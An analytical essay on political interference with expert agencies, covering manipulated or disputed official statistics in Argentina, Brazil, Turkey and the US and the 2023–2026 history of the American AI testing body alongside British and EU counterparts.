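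The dispute is mainly about secret resistance. When an official openly argues with a minister, objects in writing, refuses an illegal order or resigns, the government can still overrule or replace him. Most people who believe in loyalty to elected governments accept all of these forms of resistance, and arguing was the most common response in the Brazilian survey. Persuasion's *The Problem of the Mad King* accepts that resistance is sometimes justified but warns that officials may use it to protect themselves or hide incompetence. Secret sabotage makes that abuse easier because voters and courts cannot judge an act they do not know about. It is therefore much harder to defend where elections and courts still work than where they have stopped working.

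Experts who measure or test things have a simpler duty in one respect, because a government's right to set goals does not include a right to dictate findings. Both sides of the dispute can support a statistician who refuses to change an unemployment figure.

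## Official statistics that outsiders could check

Outsiders can rarely tell whether an agency has changed a finding under political pressure, because they don't know what the honest answer would have been. Some official statistics are an exception, because anyone can record supermarket prices or compare satellite images of a forest and check the official figure against their own. Argentina, Brazil, Turkey and the United States have all removed senior statisticians or scientists at a time when the government disliked their figures. A dismissal does not prove that anyone falsified data, and Argentina is the only one of the four where independent measurements have clearly shown that the official numbers were false.

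### The 2007 intervention in Argentina

Argentina's inflation passed 10 per cent in 2005 and stayed there in 2006, under the left-wing populist Néstor Kirchner. His government pressed INDEC, the national statistics institute, to lower the figure. *Learning from Potentially Biased Statistics* (Cavallo, Cruces and Perez-Truglia, 2016) reports that officials wanted to know which shops INDEC's staff visited, and wanted the index to use government-controlled prices even for goods the shops did not have in stock.

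Graciela Bevacqua ran the team that calculated Argentina's consumer price index. She says in The Economist's *Argentina's inflation problem* (2012) that Guillermo Moreno, the secretary of domestic trade, tried to make her drop decimals instead of rounding them. This would turn monthly inflation of 1.9 per cent into 1 per cent and cut the annual rate from 25.3 to 12.7 per cent.

INDEC had withstood such pressure before. According to Quartz, a minister in the military dictatorship set up a separate price index without meat in 1979 to disguise inflation, but INDEC kept publishing the one with meat. In early 2007 Kirchner's government went further and replaced the people who did the calculations, dismissing Bevacqua and giving her job to Moreno's assistant. Official monthly inflation fell from 1.1 per cent in January to 0.4 per cent in February. INDEC also stopped publishing several detailed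 price series and never disclosed how it had changed its methods.

### Checking the index against online prices

For *Online and Official Price Indexes*, Cavallo (2013) used software to record the prices on the website of Argentina's largest supermarket every day from October 2007 to March 2011. He averaged the price changes within each category of goods, combined the categories using INDEC's weights, and compared the result with the official index for the same categories. Online prices rose by an average of 20.1 per cent a year, and the official index by 8.4 per cent.

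Prices on one supermarket's website might not represent prices across a whole country, so Cavallo made the same comparison in four other countries. In Chile, average inflation was 3.0 per cent online and 3.2 per cent in the official figures. The gap was a little over 1 percentage point in Brazil and Colombia, and 2 points in Venezuela, where inflation was nearly 30 per cent. Hugo Chávez was Venezuela's president at the time, so a populist government with high inflation does not necessarily falsify its price index.

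INDEC's head, Ana María Edwin, defended the new figures in The Economist. She argued that the old index had exaggerated inflation by ignoring agreements that capped some prices, and that INDEC was right to drop goods whose prices jumped, because poor people stop buying them. Cavallo's data contradict her first argument, since price-controlled goods became more expensive about as fast as everything else because shops raised prices sharply when each control ended. Her second argument is also unconvincing, because even an index built from the same data using only the product with the lowest inflation in each narrow category often rose twice as fast as the official one.

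The official rate rose and fell with the online rate, but at about a third of its level. Cavallo infers that somebody probably changed the total at the end of the process, where only a handful of employees would see it. This is a guess, and Edwin's own account suggests INDEC also altered the treatment of individual goods.

Outsiders could also compare a false statistic with the agency's other figures. By late 2012 INDEC put consumer inflation at about 10 per cent, but the price measure in its national accounts was rising by nearly 20 per cent and wages by nearly 30. Cavallo and colleagues explain that INDEC could not make all three equally low, because economic growth would then have come out at an implausible 15 per cent or more. The false prices also lowered the official poverty rate. INDEC reported that 9.9 per cent of people were poor in early 2011, but the share was 25.9 per cent when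 calculated with Cavallo's prices.

### Fines, censure and repair

Other measures of Argentine prices gave results similar to Cavallo's. Bevacqua set up her own survey of shops in Buenos Aires, several provinces kept publishing their own indexes, and private forecasters sold estimates to clients. Cavallo had a commercial interest in showing that his method worked, because he co-founded PriceStats, a company that sells price data, but some of the similar results came from provincial offices that had no such interest.

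In February 2011 Moreno demanded that private forecasters reveal their methods. Most refused, and in March he fined several of them 500,000 pesos each. A judge rejected the fines in May, but in September the government threatened to prosecute anyone who kept publishing estimates. Opposition members of Congress, who were immune from prosecution, published an average of the private estimates instead. The provinces were easier to silence because they depended on federal money, and seven announced that they would stop publishing. *The Billion Prices Project* (Cavallo and Rigobon, 2016) notes that collecting prices from abroad was particularly useful at this stage.

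The table compares Argentina's official inflation rate with independent ones. The figures for 2012 come from MercoPress' *Last year's official inflation in Argentina* (2013), and those for 2013 come from MercoPress (2014) and Fox News' *Argentina says 2013 inflation nearly 11 percent* (2015).

| Period | Official annual inflation | Independent estimate | Basis of the independent estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
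| October 2007 to March 2011 (average) | 8.4% | 20.1% | Cavallo's online supermarket prices |
| Early 2012 | 9.7% | 24.4% | PriceStats' online prices |
| 2012 | 10.8% | 25.6% | Congress average of private estimates |
| 2013 | 10.9% | 28.4% | Congress average of private estimates |

The false figures deceived few people. Unions used independent estimates in wage negotiations, and the government raised the minimum wage by about 25 per cent in both 2011 and 2012. In December 2012 Cavallo and colleagues surveyed some 3,100 Argentines. The researchers gave most respondents an inflation figure, varying the number and whether its source was official. People reacted to an official rate of 10 per cent much as they did to an unofficial rate of 20 per cent, which was roughly the right correction. Cristina Fernández de Kirchner, who succeeded her husband as president, won 54 per cent of the vote in 2011,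 but only 24 per cent of the sample had voted for her, so the wider public may have trusted INDEC more.

Exposure did not make the government stop. The IMF requires its members to supply accurate data, and in July 2011 it found Argentina in breach of this duty. The IMF (2013) then formally censured the country for making too little progress. Argentina introduced a new index in January 2014, but within months that index also began to diverge from independent estimates.

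INDEC began to repair the index only after the opposition won the 2015 election. The new government brought Bevacqua back but dismissed her again two months later. It suspended the index while INDEC rebuilt it, and the IMF (2016) lifted its censure in November 2016. *Serie completa de inflación de Argentina de 1943 a 2016* (Cavallo and Bertolotto, 2016) used rival measurements to fill the gap in the record. It joined the official index up to 2006 to the province of San Luis's index for most of 2007 and to online prices after that.

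The damage to trust has lasted longer. In February 2026 INDEC's head, Marco Lavagna, resigned days before the institute was due to launch an updated index. MercoPress (2026) reports that the existing index still used spending patterns from 2004 and that Javier Milei's government postponed the new one until inflation had fallen further. The American Statistical Association accused the government of interfering again (*LinkedIn post on Argentina CPI situation*, 2026). The economy minister had said a week earlier that the update would make almost no difference, and INDEC's technical director had taken over as head. Letting a government choose when to update an index is bad practice, but openly using an outdated method is very different from inventing the result.

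### Brazil's deforestation data

Brazil's space research institute, INPE, tracks deforestation in the Amazon with DETER, an alert system that detects new clearings quickly so that inspectors can act, and PRODES, a slower annual survey that measures the total area cleared. In July 2019 INPE reported that the alerts for June covered 88 per cent more deforestation than a year earlier. President Jair Bolsonaro called the data "a lie" and accused INPE's director, Ricardo Galvão, of working for an NGO, according to Scientific American's *Brazil’s Sacked Space Director Speaks Out on Attacks on Science*. Galvão lost his post on 2 August, and the Associated Press (2019) reported that his term had been due to run until the following year.

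The government had a limited point about the alerts. Mongabay's *Future of Amazon deforestation data in doubt as research head sacked* (2019) notes that INPE itself warned against treating them as exact measures of year-to-year change. But the annual survey later confirmed a sharp rise in deforestation. Loggers and farmers had cleared 10,129 square kilometres in the year to July 2019, about a third more than the year before.

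INPE kept publishing unfavourable figures under Bolsonaro, though sometimes late. Its 2021 report put deforestation at 13,235 square kilometres, the most in 15 years. The report was dated 27 October, but the government released it on 18 November, after that year's UN climate conference had ended. The government evidently influenced the timing, but if it had also controlled the number, it probably would not have let INPE publish one so high.

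The deforestation figures probably survived because so many people could check them. The annual survey relies largely on images from American Landsat satellites, which anyone can download for free. INPE also publishes maps of the clearings, so a critic can check whether the trees in a particular patch of forest are gone. The Brazilian research institute Imazon and the University of Maryland run their own satellite monitoring, so a false INPE figure would soon have stood out.

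INPE's specialists also mostly stayed in place. Physics World's *Outrage as Brazil’s president casts doubt on Amazon deforestation rate* (2019) reports that the provisional director was an air force officer, but had studied remote sensing at INPE. Bolsonaro may also have felt less need to change the figures, since he could weaken environmental enforcement whatever they were.

### Turkey's disputed inflation rate

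President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan dismissed Sait Erdal Dinçer, the head of Turkey's statistics institute, TurkStat, in January 2022, after less than a year in the post. TurkStat had already changed heads repeatedly. Weeks before the dismissal, it had reported annual inflation of 36 per cent, the highest in 19 years. Critics of the government thought this was far too low and pointed to ENAG, a group of academics that had begun publishing its own inflation rate in 2020 and put the figure at 83 per cent. TurkStat had filed a criminal complaint against the group in 2021.

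The Istanbul Chamber of Commerce publishes a third measure, which covers only that city.

| Year to December | TurkStat | Istanbul Chamber of Commerce | ENAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 36% | 34% | 83% |
| 2022 | 64% | 93% | 138% |
| 2023 | 65% | 75% | 127% |
| 2024 | 44% | 55% | 83% |

Over these four years, prices rose to 5.3 times their starting level according to TurkStat, 7 times according to the Chamber and 18 times according to ENAG. The price of a dollar in lira rose to almost five times its starting level. If ENAG's figure were right, Turkish prices in dollars would have nearly quadrupled, which is hard to believe, so ENAG probably overstates inflation by a wide margin.

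The Chamber's figures still suggest that official inflation may have been too low from 2022, although rents and other costs may have risen faster in Istanbul than elsewhere. TurkStat made the question harder to settle in June 2022, when it stopped publishing the average prices of individual goods. Economists had used those averages to compare the institute's prices with those in shops. ENAG has not released its full price data either, so outsiders cannot work out exactly why its inflation rate differs from TurkStat's.

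### The dismissal of the American labour statistics commissioner

On 1 August 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that the economy had added only 73,000 jobs in July. It also cut its earlier estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000. Hours later Donald Trump dismissed the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, and claimed without evidence that the figures were rigged.

Such revisions are normal. The bureau surveys employers every month and publishes a first estimate before all of them have replied, then corrects it as more answers arrive. Career staff calculate the results, and the commissioner sees them only once they are finished. William Beach, whom Trump had appointed commissioner in his first term, publicly defended McEntarfer and the process.

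McEntarfer's deputy, a career official, took over, and the figures in the following months showed no sign of being changed to please the president. In September the bureau reported just 22,000 new jobs for August and revised June to a loss of 13,000, the first monthly loss since 2020. In February 2026 it cut its estimate of job growth during 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000 in its annual revision, which compares its survey with tax records that nearly all employers must file with their state. A false monthly figure would therefore eventually conflict with records that the states also hold.

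To replace McEntarfer, Trump first chose a critic of the bureau from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, but he withdrew the nomination in September. In January 2026 he picked one of the bureau's own economists. Quartz compared McEntarfer's dismissal with Bevacqua's. The dismissals look alike, but Argentina's official inflation rate fell sharply within a month of the government's intervention, and nothing similar happened to the American jobs figures.

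The American data did become less reliable, through neglect rather than falsification. In 2025 the bureau stopped collecting prices in several cities because it lacked staff, and it had to estimate more of the missing prices. It never published a consumer price index for October because a government shutdown had stopped the work, and the way it handled the missing rents then made inflation look lower than it was for several months.

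### Which safeguards worked

Bevacqua's former colleagues told the public about the manipulation almost at once, and INDEC employees demonstrated every month from February 2007. They could not stop it, because the government had replaced the people in charge of the calculation. In Brazil and the United States, the governments mainly removed the head of the agency. Career staff seem best able to protect a figure when they still control how it is produced.

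A sudden loss of detail is a better warning sign than the dismissal of an official. INDEC withdrew detailed price series and TurkStat withdrew its list of prices, which made their figures harder to check. Publishing the raw data protects a figure more than publishing the method alone, because outsiders can then repeat the calculation. Satellite archives let them do this years later. Past prices are harder to recover because shops keep no public record of them. Cavallo and Bertolotto had to use San Luis's index for most of 2007 because nobody had collected online prices yet.

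Rival measurements worked in Argentina because there were several of them and the government could not punish everyone who produced one. Turkey's experience shows that relying on a single rival measurement is weaker, especially when its data are not open. Rival measurements also depend on official statistics more than they may appear to. Cavallo took his category weights from INDEC, and online prices leave out most services.

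Outside checks are also much better at catching large lies than small ones. Argentina's gap of 12 points was obvious, but Cavallo's online inflation rates differed from the official ones by more than a point even in Brazil and Colombia, where he had no reason to suspect manipulation. A government that understated inflation by half a point each year could therefore probably do so without being caught. After ten years, a pension linked to the official rate would be worth about 5 per cent less than it should be.

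In these four cases, somebody outside the government could measure the same thing, which is not typical of official findings. Few outsiders can interview thousands of households about unemployment or repeat a confidential safety test of a medicine or an AI model. If governments falsify findings of that kind, outsiders like Cavallo may not be able to detect it.

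## The record of the agencies that test frontier AI models

The American body that tests frontier AI models has had three names in three years, and it lost two directors within four months in 2026. Much of what outsiders know about its treatment that year comes from anonymous officials. Most of its tests are also confidential, so outsiders cannot check their results.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

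The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 on President Joe Biden's instructions, without an act of Congress. It placed the institute in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement laboratory. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, had been an economic adviser in Biden's White House. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their models before release. By the end of that year it had published results for one model from each company, in joint reports with its British counterpart.

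Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office. The institute survived, but Kelly left in February 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that NIST had no permanent director either and that staff feared mass layoffs. The government was then dismissing probationary employees, and the institute was so new that many of its staff were still on probation. The institute has lost staff since, though the number is not public.

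The institute's purpose also began to change. In March 2025 Wired reported that NIST had removed mentions of "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from its instructions to the institute's outside research partners and had asked them to reduce "ideological bias". In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) quotes him as saying at the time that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". NIST slides (2025) describe CAISI as industry's main point of contact in the government. It was also told to assess foreign AI systems and to resist burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

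Writing for an advocacy group that supports AI safeguards, MacKenzie judged in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that the center's core mission was continuing under a new name. MacKenzie was largely right about the testing, since CAISI kept its voluntary agreements with companies. But its best-known public evaluations were now of Chinese models. In September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. It evaluated another DeepSeek model in April 2026, according to NIST.

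These findings could still be right even though they suited a government that wanted to beat China. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so other researchers can download the same model and repeat the tests. They cannot do this with an unreleased American model, so CAISI's results for those models are much easier to alter or suppress without anyone noticing.

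### Two directors in four months

In April 2026 the administration chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to run CAISI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) says he was reportedly pushed out after four days.

The most likely reason is that he had worked at Anthropic. In February the Defense Department had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" because it would not drop contract terms that limited the use of its models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge later found this unconstitutional, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). Rejecting a qualified person because of the government's quarrel with his old company would be politicization. However, an ordinary government might also hesitate to let someone oversee tests of models that his recent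 colleagues had built, a concern the administration should have considered before hiring him.

His replacement, Chris Fall, was qualified for the post. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, reports that he had held senior posts at the Office of Naval Research and MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, and had led the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. On 5 May CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. Reuters reported in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) that the Commerce Department had removed the announcement from its website within a week. The link later led to CAISI's site, so the deletion does not show that anyone cancelled the agreements.

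Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce Department official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that his appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a new director within weeks. In early November CAISI still had only an acting director, Arvind Raman, who also runs all of NIST. An agency can do good technical work under an acting head, but running NIST leaves Raman little time to defend CAISI.

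### The June 2026 executive order

Anthropic's Mythos, which is unusually good at finding security flaws in software, changed the administration's attitude to testing. The company at first gave only about 40 organisations access, because the same ability could help criminals break into banks and hospitals. By early May the White House's cyber office was discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of AI used by federal, state and local governments, according to two unnamed sources cited in Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). A separate draft order would have given the government 90 days to test new frontier models. CyberScoop reported that Trump postponed the order hours before its planned announcement.

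The order he signed on 2 June invites developers to give the government access to a model up to 30 days before they release it more widely. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) must set up a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* notes that the NSA decides which models are powerful enough to be covered. The NSA's director also decides when to share the results with developers and researchers.

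Participation is voluntary. The order gives the government no power to stop the release if the 30 days run out before the tests are finished, or if the company disputes a flaw the testers find.

The Commerce Department, whose Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had been testing these models since 2024, is only consulted on the design of the process. Unnamed sources told the Wall Street Journal that some officials complained that the order gave a new group work CAISI was already doing. The choice of agencies is partly defensible, because the NSA knows far more than NIST about cyberattacks and can handle secret intelligence. But the Brennan Center points out that CISA had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials under Trump, that the NSA's leadership had undergone a political purge in 2025, and that the Treasury lacks the expertise to lead. The government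 was therefore moving work away from a small, functioning team, partly to agencies it had weakened.

### The pause in public reports

Amrith Ramkumar first reported the restrictions in the Wall Street Journal on 9 June, in *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises his article. Officials, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, reportedly told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the order. CAISI could continue testing and sharing results inside the government. All of this comes from unnamed sources. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied it, telling the newspaper only that many agencies were contributing to Trump's AI agenda.

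Any government might reasonably withhold a detailed report on how a model breaks into a power company's network, because it could help an attacker. That does not justify withholding every finding, since CAISI could publish a model's overall score or the general kind of weakness without giving instructions. NIST describes CAISI's job as leading *unclassified* evaluations.

Congress objected earlier than later press accounts suggest. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and the White House science adviser on 26 June, whereas the Associated Press dates Congress's questions to August. The letter, published in the Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), praises the NSA's work and asks that CAISI be allowed to publish as much as possible. Budd mainly argues that American companies and researchers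 benefit from CAISI's reports, particularly those on Chinese models. A senator from the president's own party can make this argument without mentioning independence.

The pause was either incomplete from the start or later partly lifted. CAISI finished an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on 8 July, and NIST has since posted it. CAISI (2026) judged that the model was probably the most capable of its kind when it was released. By early December, NIST was also listing new guidance on preparing for incidents during AI training and testing, and a draft on measuring how much AI helps people carry out a task. The draft is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

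The body is publishing methods again, and it has published at least one assessment of a Chinese model. Full public evaluations of the newest American models would be a better sign that the restrictions have ended, because a company or the White House would have the most reason to withhold those results.

### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department showed that a government can stop a model without a licensing law. Its Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports of sensitive technology, told Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with extra safeguards, to the public that week.

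Export controls can cover access as well as shipments. American law can treat a foreign engineer's use of a controlled technology in California as an export to the engineer's country. An AI company can't easily check every customer's nationality, which probably explains why a ban on access by foreigners led to a withdrawal for everyone. Sy and Hudgins of PBS called the step unprecedented. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that the models returned on 1 July and that OpenAI limited the release of its next model at the government's request. It concludes that the voluntary framework works like a licensing system in practice.

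No public evidence shows that CAISI's findings played any part in this decision. According to the Brennan Center, the department apparently acted on another company's warning that foreign adversaries could bypass the models' restrictions on finding software flaws. The classified tests in the June order did not yet exist. CAISI may have examined the models under its agreement with Anthropic, and officials in the same department may have read its results. Because its reports were on hold, outsiders could not tell whether its testers agreed with the decision, disagreed or were never asked.

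A competitor's tip may be true, and a government might regret ignoring it, but the competitor also gains if its rival's product is unavailable for almost three weeks. Expert testing bodies exist to check such claims. The Brennan Center adds that Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon raised suspicions of a political motive, which allies of the administration have denied. Neither side can settle the matter without the technical evidence. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework.

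### Reporting to the White House

In the autumn Trump ordered the executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) explains. So CAISI became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its mission is still voluntary testing, with a focus on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page.

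On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate policy. The next day, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, would run AI policy from the White House. In November Clayton also became temporary head of the White House cyber office, according to *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Cairncross led that office when he reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing.

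A month after the announcement, the Associated Press reported that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), relies on two former government officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. It does not name the office, so any link to Clayton is a guess. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISSI.

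Critics fear that the administration could change or bury findings to please technology companies. Even without an explicit order, staff who expect the White House to dislike a result may test the question less thoroughly or describe the answer more gently, which would be a form of feigned loyalty. The president also deals directly with the heads of the companies whose models CAISI tests, and some of them have given money to him or his projects.

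Other people quoted in the story think that closeness to the president could bring CAISSI more prominence and perhaps more money. This is plausible, because as a small unit inside a measurement laboratory, CAISSI had so little influence in June that the president's order gave the main testing work to other agencies. If its staff can now warn the White House directly about a dangerous model, someone with the power to act may listen.

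Both readings can be correct, because a testing body might gain influence over decisions while losing freedom to report its findings. The visible changes so far fit the pessimistic reading somewhat better, since the reported pause in publication and the loss of two directors have already happened, while the extra money has not appeared. But the arrangement was only weeks old when the story came out, and the return of published guidance is some evidence for the optimistic reading.

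Very little has changed in law. The Associated Press calls CAISI an independent division of the Commerce Department, but it never had formal independence, so the Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* could not take any away.

### Money and the bills before Congress

CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press. IFP, a think tank that wants Congress to spend more on CAISSI, puts the agency's operating budget at $15 million, though the two figures may count different things. IFP estimates that CAISSI would need at least $84 million a year to carry out all the tasks in Trump's 2025 AI plan that relate to preparing for new AI capabilities. By either figure, the government has asked for far more work than it funds. But the budget was also about $10 million under Biden, so the shortage of money is poor evidence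 of hostility to experts in this case.

IFP also suggests a foundation that could raise outside money to help NIST recruit. The money might fill posts that government salaries are too low to fill, but if AI companies donated, they would be helping to pay the people who test their models.

Committees in both houses approved bills in 2024 to establish the institute in law, but neither passed. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three newer proposals, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

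| Proposal | Main difference from the others |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft with one Republican backer) | Puts government evaluators inside AI companies and makes developers liable for some unintended harm |

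The largest change would be to base the government's power to test on a law rather than a secretary's decision. A commerce secretary can now rename CAISI, change its mission or close it without asking Congress. Abolishing a regulator created by Congress would require another law, but the president could still starve it of funds or leave its top post empty, as the Mexican government did with several of its autonomous bodies.

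A law would probably not protect the regulator's head from dismissal, because blocking a model is enforcement, and any exception to *Slaughter* is more likely to cover a body that only tests and reports. Congress may therefore have to choose between giving a testing body strong powers and giving its head a protected term, unless it assigns testing and enforcement to separate bodies.

### Britain's institute and the EU's AI Office

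The British and European bodies have more money or more power than CAISSI, but neither is an independent regulator.

| | CAISSI | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Decision of the Commerce Department | Decision of ministers | Commission decision of January 2024, with powers from the EU's AI Act |
| Who appoints the head | Commerce Department | The technology ministry | European Commission |
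| Funding | $10 million a year | About eight times as much | Part of the Commission's budget |
| Access to models | Voluntary | Voluntary | Can demand documents and access |
| Power over a model's release | None | None | Can require a company to restrict or withdraw it |
| Legal duty to publish test results | No | No | No |

Britain's institute grew out of a taskforce that the Conservative government set up in 2023 with £100 million. Its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, reported directly to the prime minister, which helped the taskforce recruit well-known researchers quickly and gave it standing with AI companies. The optimistic reading of White House control therefore has a precedent. The connection to the prime minister has continued under Labour, with Keir Starmer making the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, his adviser on AI in 2025.

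Britain's AI Security Institute publishes much of its research and gives away its testing software, but no law requires it to. It does not certify models as safe. Labour ministers said in 2024 that they would make it more independent by law, but Parliament had not passed such a law by December 2026. Britain's advantage over the United States is therefore mainly in funding and custom, and a populist government with a majority could close or silence the institute about as easily as an American president could silence CAISI.

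The EU's AI Office has much stronger powers. It is part of the Commission, the EU's executive, and enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint outside experts to do so. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a company that breaks these rules up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the company can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice. A scientific panel, whose members must be independent of AI companies, can alert the office to a dangerous model.

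Nobody outside the Commission protects the head of the AI Office from reassignment, but no prime minister can appoint or dismiss the head either. In Hungary, by contrast, Viktor Orbán could choose the president of the national competition authority. A populist turn in one member state would therefore matter little to the AI Office, but one in several large states could change the Commission itself and the laws it enforces.

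The duty to publish test results is weak in all three places. The AI Act requires the Commission to keep a public list of the models it considers a risk to the whole EU market, but does not require it to release its evaluation findings. The Act also requires officials to protect companies' trade secrets. In each of the three places, the public learns about a bad test result only if the government or the company decides to reveal it.

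### Redirection by governments that are not populist

Political leaders, most of them not populists, have changed the direction of all three bodies. In February 2025 Britain's Labour government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, four months before Lutnick made a similar change. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the institute would focus on crime and national security, not on bias or freedom of speech. Unlike Lutnick, Kyle did not attack his institute's past work, but both men moved their experts away from questions that the AI industry and the Trump administration disliked.

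The European Commission has also changed course. In February 2025 it announced it would withdraw a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI, and in November it proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. European companies had lobbied for relief, and the American government had criticised EU technology rules. Even Biden, whose administration founded the American institute, chose a member of his White House staff to lead it.

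A new name or a narrower mission is therefore weak evidence that a government is treating its testers in a populist way. The American record differs more clearly in the removal of a new director within days and the reported order to stop publishing. The order matters more for the public because it concerns findings rather than goals, but it is also one of the claims that still rely on unnamed sources.

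## What the evidence implies for agencies that test AI

The studies of mayors' offices, ministries, regulators and statistics institutes cover many thousands of officials, but hardly any of them did work like AI testing. An AI testing body has a small staff who could earn several times as much at an AI company. It gets access to unreleased models only if their developers agree, keeps most of its results secret, and has a new model to test every few months. Some of these differences would make political interference more damaging than it was in the institutions studied, and others would make it less damaging.

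### What each move would do to AI testing

A purge would do damage quickly, because in a small team only two or three people may know how to test whether a model can help someone make a virus. They might also leave without being dismissed. Bertelli and Lewis found that executives with good outside offers are more likely to stay if their skills are specific to one agency, but every AI company can use a tester's skills.

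Good outside offers should also make experts less likely to feign loyalty under pressure. In Morelli and Sasso's model, the expert feigns loyalty partly because she values her post. If she could get an equally good job the next day and everything else in the earlier example stayed the same, feigning loyalty would be worth −0.44 to her and refusing −0.12, so she would refuse. A government that pressured such testers would face vacancies, which outsiders can notice more easily than obedience. But some testers may value the post for reasons other than pay. Few other jobs let a person examine several rival companies' unreleased models, and someone who cares about that might tolerate a lot of pressure to stay.

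A loyal director could get lenient results without anyone falsifying anything. The result of a safety test depends on how hard the testers try to make the model misbehave. If testers have a one-in-ten chance each day of finding a way round a model's safeguards, they have a 27 per cent chance of finding one in three days and an 88 per cent chance in twenty. A director who sets the deadlines, chooses the models and edits the summaries therefore has much more influence over findings than the American labour statistics commissioner, who sees the jobs figures only after career staff have finished them.

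Budget cuts look like a smaller threat in the United States, where Congress has mostly protected science budgets and CAISI's is too small to be worth cutting. But an underfunded testing body may come to depend on the industry. Thorough tests of the newest models need a lot of computing power, and testers who cannot pay for it must ask the developers for help or test less. Missed tests are also hard to make up for later. INDEC's successors filled the gap in Argentina's price record years afterward, but if testers don't examine a model before its release, the public may already be using it when they find a flaw.

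Bypassing an agency takes the least effort, and the American government has already begun to get safety information from companies by other routes. Donald Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force after meeting the leaders of the largest AI companies (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). The Force is meant to carry out an accord with six developers. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, may let the industry set up its own organisation for safety standards. In October the Force told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026).

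Incident reports are useful, and the Force may share them with CAISSI. But developers have little reason to give time and secrets to testers whose results nobody in power reads. Andrés Manuel López Obrador also built parallel structures in Mexico, but the regulators he bypassed still had legal powers over companies. Because CAISSI has no such powers, it could lose its access even if nobody decides to close it.

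A government can easily take work away from a testing agency whose powers don't rest on a law or treaty. Thatcher, Stone Sweet and Rangoni found that politicians rarely take powers back for good, but they mostly studied bodies that had such a legal basis. In June 2026, Trump moved the main tests of AI models' cyberattack abilities from CAISSI to other agencies by signing an order. Whether such a transfer does harm depends on which agency receives the work. The National Security Agency may run better tests than CAISSI, but it tells the public less about them.

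### Secrecy, consent and speed

Economists could expose Argentina's false inflation rate because anyone can record prices. Outsiders can similarly test an AI model once it is on sale, by paying to use it and trying to get past its safeguards. If a government wrongly announced that a popular model never helps with biological weapons, somebody would probably disprove it within weeks. But outsiders cannot test a closed model with its safeguards removed, or a model that a company uses only internally. Government access matters most for these tests, and a false result from them could go undetected for a long time.

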